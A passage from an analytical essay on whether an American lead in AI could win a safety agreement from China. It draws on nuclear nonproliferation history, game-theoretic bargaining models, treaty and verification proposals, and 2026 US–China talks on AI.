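Stafford and Trager consider the treaty remarkably successful. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear powers could grow enormously within a decade. About 40 countries are now capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without them.

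American protection probably did as much as technology to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on the United States to defend them, so they had less need for bombs of their own. But security promises work only if the countries that make them keep them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances, and Russia later invaded. A country deciding whether to give up dangerous AI in return for a promise would have reason to consider this precedent.

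Sharing technology also carried risks. In 1974, India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The leading exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Suppliers that insisted on safeguards would no longer lose sales to less careful competitors within the group. The group controlled inputs, as today's chip controls do, but the two main rivals ran it together.

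### What parity made possible

The superpowers first limited their own long-range arsenals in 1972. In one agreement they restricted missile defences to two sites each, and in another they froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. By then each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Rough equality removed some of the obstacles that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Neither country had to disarm first, because both could accept similar limits at the same time. Extra warheads added little to the security of a country that could already destroy its enemy. Each side could also count the other's launchers by satellite, so the Soviet Union did not have to admit the inspectors Stalin had refused.

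The agreements did not cap the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. The campaign group ControlAI concedes in *Cold War to Code War* that these early treaties did not really reduce arsenals, but argues that they prepared the way for later ones that did.

Equality alone does not explain the restraint. The United States was still well ahead of the Soviet Union when the IAEA opened, and had far more warheads in 1968. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and satellites had made it easier to check compliance. Hatz reports a more careful version of the argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Mutual vulnerability does not require equal numbers of warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe also include equal military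 strength among the very different circumstances in which international control might have succeeded in the 1940s.

A supporter of Aschenbrenner could reply that the American monopoly was never a decisive advantage. Thirteen bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union, whereas superintelligence might defeat anyone. This objection is fair, and it means the events of 1946 cannot show what an overwhelming lead would achieve. But it also means nonproliferation is not a precedent for using such a lead to obtain a treaty from a main rival, because no country has ever done so.

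The history better supports a joint policy. The United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies, but both lost something whenever another country got the bomb, so they could work together to prevent it. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states long before they agreed to limit themselves. American technology and protection would still help persuade other countries to take part.

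### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from policies that failed for nuclear weapons or would fail for AI. Several differences make it risky to expect a similar treaty for AI.

In 1946, the US government owned the bombs, the factories and the secret research, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies own most of today's frontier AI. The government can give these companies orders, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but any agreement would also affect their investors, employees and customers, who could lobby against it. Negotiators would have to restrain several competing companies in each country rather than a single state programme.

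AI models are also far easier to copy than bombs. Fuchs could send Moscow a design but not a working weapon, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, since few companies can make the best ones. But chips are harder for inspectors to detect because they aren't radioactive, and a country with stolen weights can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips. Still, Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks governments could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as some nuclear treaties if they focused on chips and developed the methods in advance.

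Most countries had no nuclear industry in the 1950s and 1960s, so forgoing nuclear weapons did their economies very little harm. AI was already in commercial use around the world before governments began discussing treaties on it. Its civilian and military uses are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Reactor fuel usually needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers.

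A country may also never reach a point where it has enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back, but they see no obvious equivalent for AI. If every improvement brings a further military advantage, two equally advanced countries might keep racing, whereas the superpowers of 1972 could safely stop.

Finally, a nuclear explosion shows beyond doubt that a country has the bomb. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days. In October, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) wrongly placed the explosion "somewhere in Siberia" rather than in Kazakhstan, but nobody at the agency doubted that it had happened. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the same kind of evidence, recognising as nuclear powers only countries that had exploded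 a device before 1967. AI has no such test, and even the size of the American lead depends on the benchmark. Before a treaty could give the leading AI powers special rights and duties, governments would have to agree on which countries those were.

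## How can a lead be turned into bargaining power?

A country that is ahead in AI can offer its rival chips, models or a slowdown in its own AI development in return for limits on dangerous AI. Timing is difficult because a leader that is far ahead has little reason to give anything up, and its rival has little reason to believe its promises. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. Two equal powers could have made the same promises, so they do not show that the American lead won anything from China.

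### What each side could trade

The United States has five main things to offer. China should value them partly by how easily the United States could take them back:

| American offer | What China would get | Could the United States take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Computing power for its own models | Only by refusing to sell more |
| Access to American models | Use of the best AI, without the means to build it | Yes, within hours |
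| Shared benefits | New medicines, technology or income | It could stop sharing new ones |
| Non-interference | Security for its government | Yes, at any time |
| American restraint | Less danger, and time in which it does not fall further behind | Yes, by speeding up again |

In return, the United States might ask China to protect its models from theft, stop publishing the weights of dangerous ones, admit inspectors, or limit how capable its AI becomes. Better security would be the easiest for China to accept, since it has its own reasons to prevent theft. A ban on publishing dangerous models would hardly slow Chinese research, but it would restrict a practice that has won Chinese companies users around the world. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. A limit on capability would be the hardest to accept, because it could leave China in second place permanently.

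### Aschenbrenner's deal

Aschenbrenner would ask China for the biggest concession when it is least able to refuse. In *Situational Awareness*, he proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence before offering a deal to China and its other adversaries. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept nonproliferation and rules on safety. He expects them to agree because they will know that they cannot win. The deal would also help the United States avoid a standoff or a last-minute attack on its AI projects. American military power would ultimately enforce the rules, as he thinks it did for nuclear weapons.

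He would not offer a treaty earlier because he expects an AI treaty between close rivals to be as unstable as an agreement to keep almost no nuclear weapons. Under such an agreement, a small secret programme could give the cheater an overwhelming advantage, and rapid technological change has the same effect. The agreements of the 1980s were much more stable because they left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly built more would still have faced destruction.

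This argument also counts against Aschenbrenner's own deal. China would have no way to respond if it accepted the deal and the United States later broke its word, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A government that fears an American attempt to overthrow it would value the promise of non-interference most, but would also be the least likely to believe it. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike while the race is still open, so a rival might attack before the United States makes the offer.

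### When would a leader trade technology for restraint?

Stafford and Trager ask when two states would keep a bargain of this kind with nobody to enforce it. Their model, in a preliminary draft from 2022, has these rules:

- Each state has a stock of AI discoveries, and one state starts ahead.
- In every period, each state decides whether to pay 1 for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
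- A discovery that only the leader has is worth *α* to it in every period. If both states have it, each gets *α*/2, so the leader gives up half the value of whatever it shares.
- Any new discovery by the state in front may turn out to be *transformative AI*, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains *τ* in every period and the loser pays *κ*.

In the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

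The bargain may hold only at certain gaps. In one of the draft's examples, *α* is 0.9, *τ* is 1 and *κ* is 4, and research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period:

| Size of the lead | Does the leader prefer a deal? | Does the follower? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | No | Yes | Race |

A follower only one discovery behind would rather try to overtake, while a leader three ahead is so likely to win that it would rather race than share. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*. Something similar happened with the Baruch Plan, when American negotiators who expected to stay ahead for decades preferred no deal to a weaker one.

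The result depends on how much the leader fears losing. If *κ* is 1 instead of 4, the follower accepts a deal at any gap, but the leader never offers one. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement possible.

Whether a lead results in a deal also depends on how useful ordinary AI is. A follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal if each discovery is worth little, but no lead is large enough to prevent a race if each is worth a great deal. Between these extremes, even a leader that is far ahead may share if accidents are harmful enough, because it wants the follower to stop experimenting. Today's AI is already valuable, which makes a deal harder, but incidents like the attack on Hugging Face give both countries more reason to want one.

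The model also suggests that sharing technology can work where money fails. Suppose a follower is six months behind and stops its research in return for monthly payments. A year later it is 18 months behind and no longer a threat, so the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the money. If the leader instead shares everything it knew six months earlier, and does so every month, the follower stays six months behind and can start racing again if the leader cheats. Money works better for some parameter values in the model, but any offer that lets the gap grow has this weakness. Offering China access to American AI models over the internet would have it, since China could use them without learning how to build them. Offering chips would not, because China could use them to resume its own research.

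The model measures the gap in discoveries rather than months, so it can't show whether today's lead of six or seven months is the right size for a deal. It also leaves out war and sabotage, and it stops once a state has transformative AI, which is when Aschenbrenner's promises would begin. But his promises could still matter earlier. In the model, losing is equally bad for both states. If the United States could convincingly make losing less bad for China alone, China should accept a deal at a smaller gap, and the United States would want one as much as before.

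### What could make the promises credible?

Each side would want to check how the other was using its computing power. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests using as a model the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes several ways to do the same for AI. One is to meter a data centre's power supply. Training a large model usually draws a lot of power in coordinated peaks, while running a finished model tends to draw less power and draw it more evenly. An operator could disguise the pattern, but at some cost.

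Another method works like a tax audit. The operator declares what its chips were used for, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. If they repeat 1% of the work, and a forbidden training run is spread over 500 pieces of it, they have a 99% chance of checking at least one of those pieces. The audit covers only declared data centres, so intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden ones using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. According to IFP, most of the promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes. An agreement that depended on them could not start immediately.

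Perfect monitoring may be unnecessary. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the follower can do research in secret. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is far off or if accidents are likely or costly, because the follower then gains too little by cheating. In another version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader instead hands over one at fixed intervals. This can also work, but the deal may collapse through bad luck, because a leader with nothing new to share looks the same as one that is cheating.

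Small, regular transfers also limit what either side can lose. Suppose the United States agreed to sell China 120,000 chips over three years, 10,000 each quarter, in return for inspections. If China expelled the inspectors after a year, it would have 40,000 chips and lose the rest. If the United States stopped deliveries after a year, China would have given up only a year of secrecy.

Neither inspections nor instalments can guarantee that the United States will leave China alone once it has superintelligence, so China would need to keep some power to respond. The American plan of 1946 tried to provide that power by spreading nuclear plants around the world, and governments could spread computing power in the same way. If a treaty placed 40 units of monitored computing power in the United States, 30 in China and 30 in other countries, an American government that broke the treaty could seize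 the 40 units on its own soil, but China would still have its 30.

The same 30 units would also help China if China cheated. This makes the arrangement unattractive to anyone who wants the largest possible lead, and American policy is moving away from it. The chip rule of November 2026 reduces the computing power that Chinese companies can use in third countries.

### Should the United States negotiate before or after it pulls ahead?

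The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes a 2024 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which proposes that a group of democracies first gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. The group would then use military superiority as a stick and the benefits of AI as a carrot. More and more countries would join, until the most hostile ones would do better to accept the same bargain, which is to "give up competing with democracies" and share the benefits. This is close to Aschenbrenner's deal, except that the offer goes first to other countries and reaches the main rivals last. Anthropic's later target of a 12- to 24-month lead is consistent with gaining an advantage before bargaining.

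IFP also wants a longer lead, partly for leverage in negotiations. It puts the present lead at about eight months and thinks policy could, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. By its figures, ending distillation would add about seven months. Raising the American advantage in computing power from tenfold to a hundredfold would add about 11 more, if each doubling is worth a little over three months, bringing the total lead to about 26 months. Unlike Aschenbrenner, IFP would start preparing for an agreement now, by discussing safety guidelines and verification methods with China.

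A longer lead gives the United States more to offer in a deal. China has less reason to make concessions for technology that it can copy. Stafford and Trager note that controls on the spread of technology preserve the value of sharing it. But in their model a longer lead can also make the leader unwilling to share. As the American lead grows, a president would gain less from a deal and give up more by making one.

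Waiting also weakens one of America's main sources of bargaining power, because an offer to sell Nvidia's products will be worth little once Huawei's are as good.

The 2025 Cairo Review essay argues that waiting is more dangerous, because Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies, using chips made there, were close to human-level AI. It also claims that American controls have blocked progress towards international safety rules. That claim looks too strong after 2026, since the two governments began talking about AI while the controls were in force.

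Brundage and Werner favour negotiating while the United States is only somewhat ahead. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, because it has the engineers and the United States cannot keep it short of computing power forever. They also expect diminishing returns to computing power, so the United States cannot count on outspending China. They see an opportunity to negotiate before Beijing fully mobilises its industry for AI. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might merge their companies into a national champion, cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

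Brundage and Werner advise the United States to compete and cooperate at once. It would tell Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the party's authority, and would back this up with work that helps everyone, such as fixing flaws in open-source software. Such reassurance could make losing less bad for China, and it is more believable from a country that is a few months ahead than from one that has already won. But Brundage and Werner do not specify what each side would give the other, and a government with a short lead has less margin if China cheats.

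In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. This would give up the American lead altogether, which they list among the proposal's drawbacks. The institute believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone.

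Their treaty limits the total number of calculations used to train a model:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, took about four times that many.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep it in a monitored facility.

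People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into better methods, because the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After three years without such a restriction, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as good as one that takes 27 times as much computation to train today.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that can automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as new training. By then, there would also be more chips in more places, and some might be in secret facilities.

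Aschenbrenner's objection about cheating applies fully here. Scher and colleagues admit that because their proposal leaves the chips in existence, a country could break the treaty and quickly catch up on superintelligence. Destroying the chips might make catching up take a decade or more, but it would also end many useful services. If the chips were kept and the treaty collapsed, the United States would have the advantage in the race that followed. It would have given up its lead in models, but could use its computing power, about ten times China's, to regain it. That may make the treaty easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

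### What had the talks produced by December?

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

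On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was therefore unwilling to offer American restraint, one of the few things China could not get by copying.

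Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims more broadly that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Bessent was closer to the talks.

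None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI becomes. The military promise is also hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. Still, Brundage and Werner recommended talks of this kind, and the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building. A working alert channel would give both governments some practice before they tried harder agreements.

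Brundage and Werner were right that Trump's interest in making deals might make talks with China possible. Those talks are a poor test of whether a lead brings leverage, because the United States asked for very little and the two countries made the same promises.

### How Beijing sees the American proposals

Xi says China and the United States should work together against the risks of AI. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he calls for more communication and coordination, and for AI to remain under human control. The article also criticizes the chip rule that Washington had issued three days before the meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

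Chinese state media were much more hostile to Amodei's slowdown plan, describing it as a way to hold China back. These outlets don't necessarily speak for the government, and it suits Beijing to portray any American safety proposal as a trick. But the suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants chip restrictions to widen the American lead. Similarly, IFP asks Washington to develop safety guidelines with China, and in the same document asks Congress to cut China off from more chipmaking machines. Beijing could see both proposals as requests to help the United States keep its lead.

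Beijing therefore seems willing to discuss accidents and human control, where both countries make the same promise, but there is no sign that it would accept a slower pace that preserved the American lead. An American proposal that included chips, or limits on American companies that China could verify, would test whether Beijing objects to slowing down or to staying behind.

### Have chips been part of the bargain?

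The United States has eased or delayed some chip restrictions, but it does not seem to have asked for safer AI in return. It allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best, and IFP lists this among the gaps in American controls. Before the Shenzhen meeting, American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes his reply when asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing: "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". This approach treats holding back on chip limits as a courtesy between leaders, which wins goodwill but no specific commitment.

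Yet his administration announced the rule on overseas data centres on the same day. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The subject did not appear in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese summary of their talks. After the summit, Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs could strain the improving relationship.

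Other subjects were easier to trade. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen said that both sides might prefer to begin with farm products because progress there is simpler and builds trust. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. If chips do enter the bargaining, the United States could easily trade them for soybean purchases or rare earths instead of limits on AI.

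Trump told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader also hands over older technology while keeping its newest, but it gets something in return. Trump linked the sale only to the age of the chips, so China could simply wait. To use the chips as leverage, he would have to demand something from China, such as a promise not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of cyber capability, and be willing to withhold the chips if China refused.
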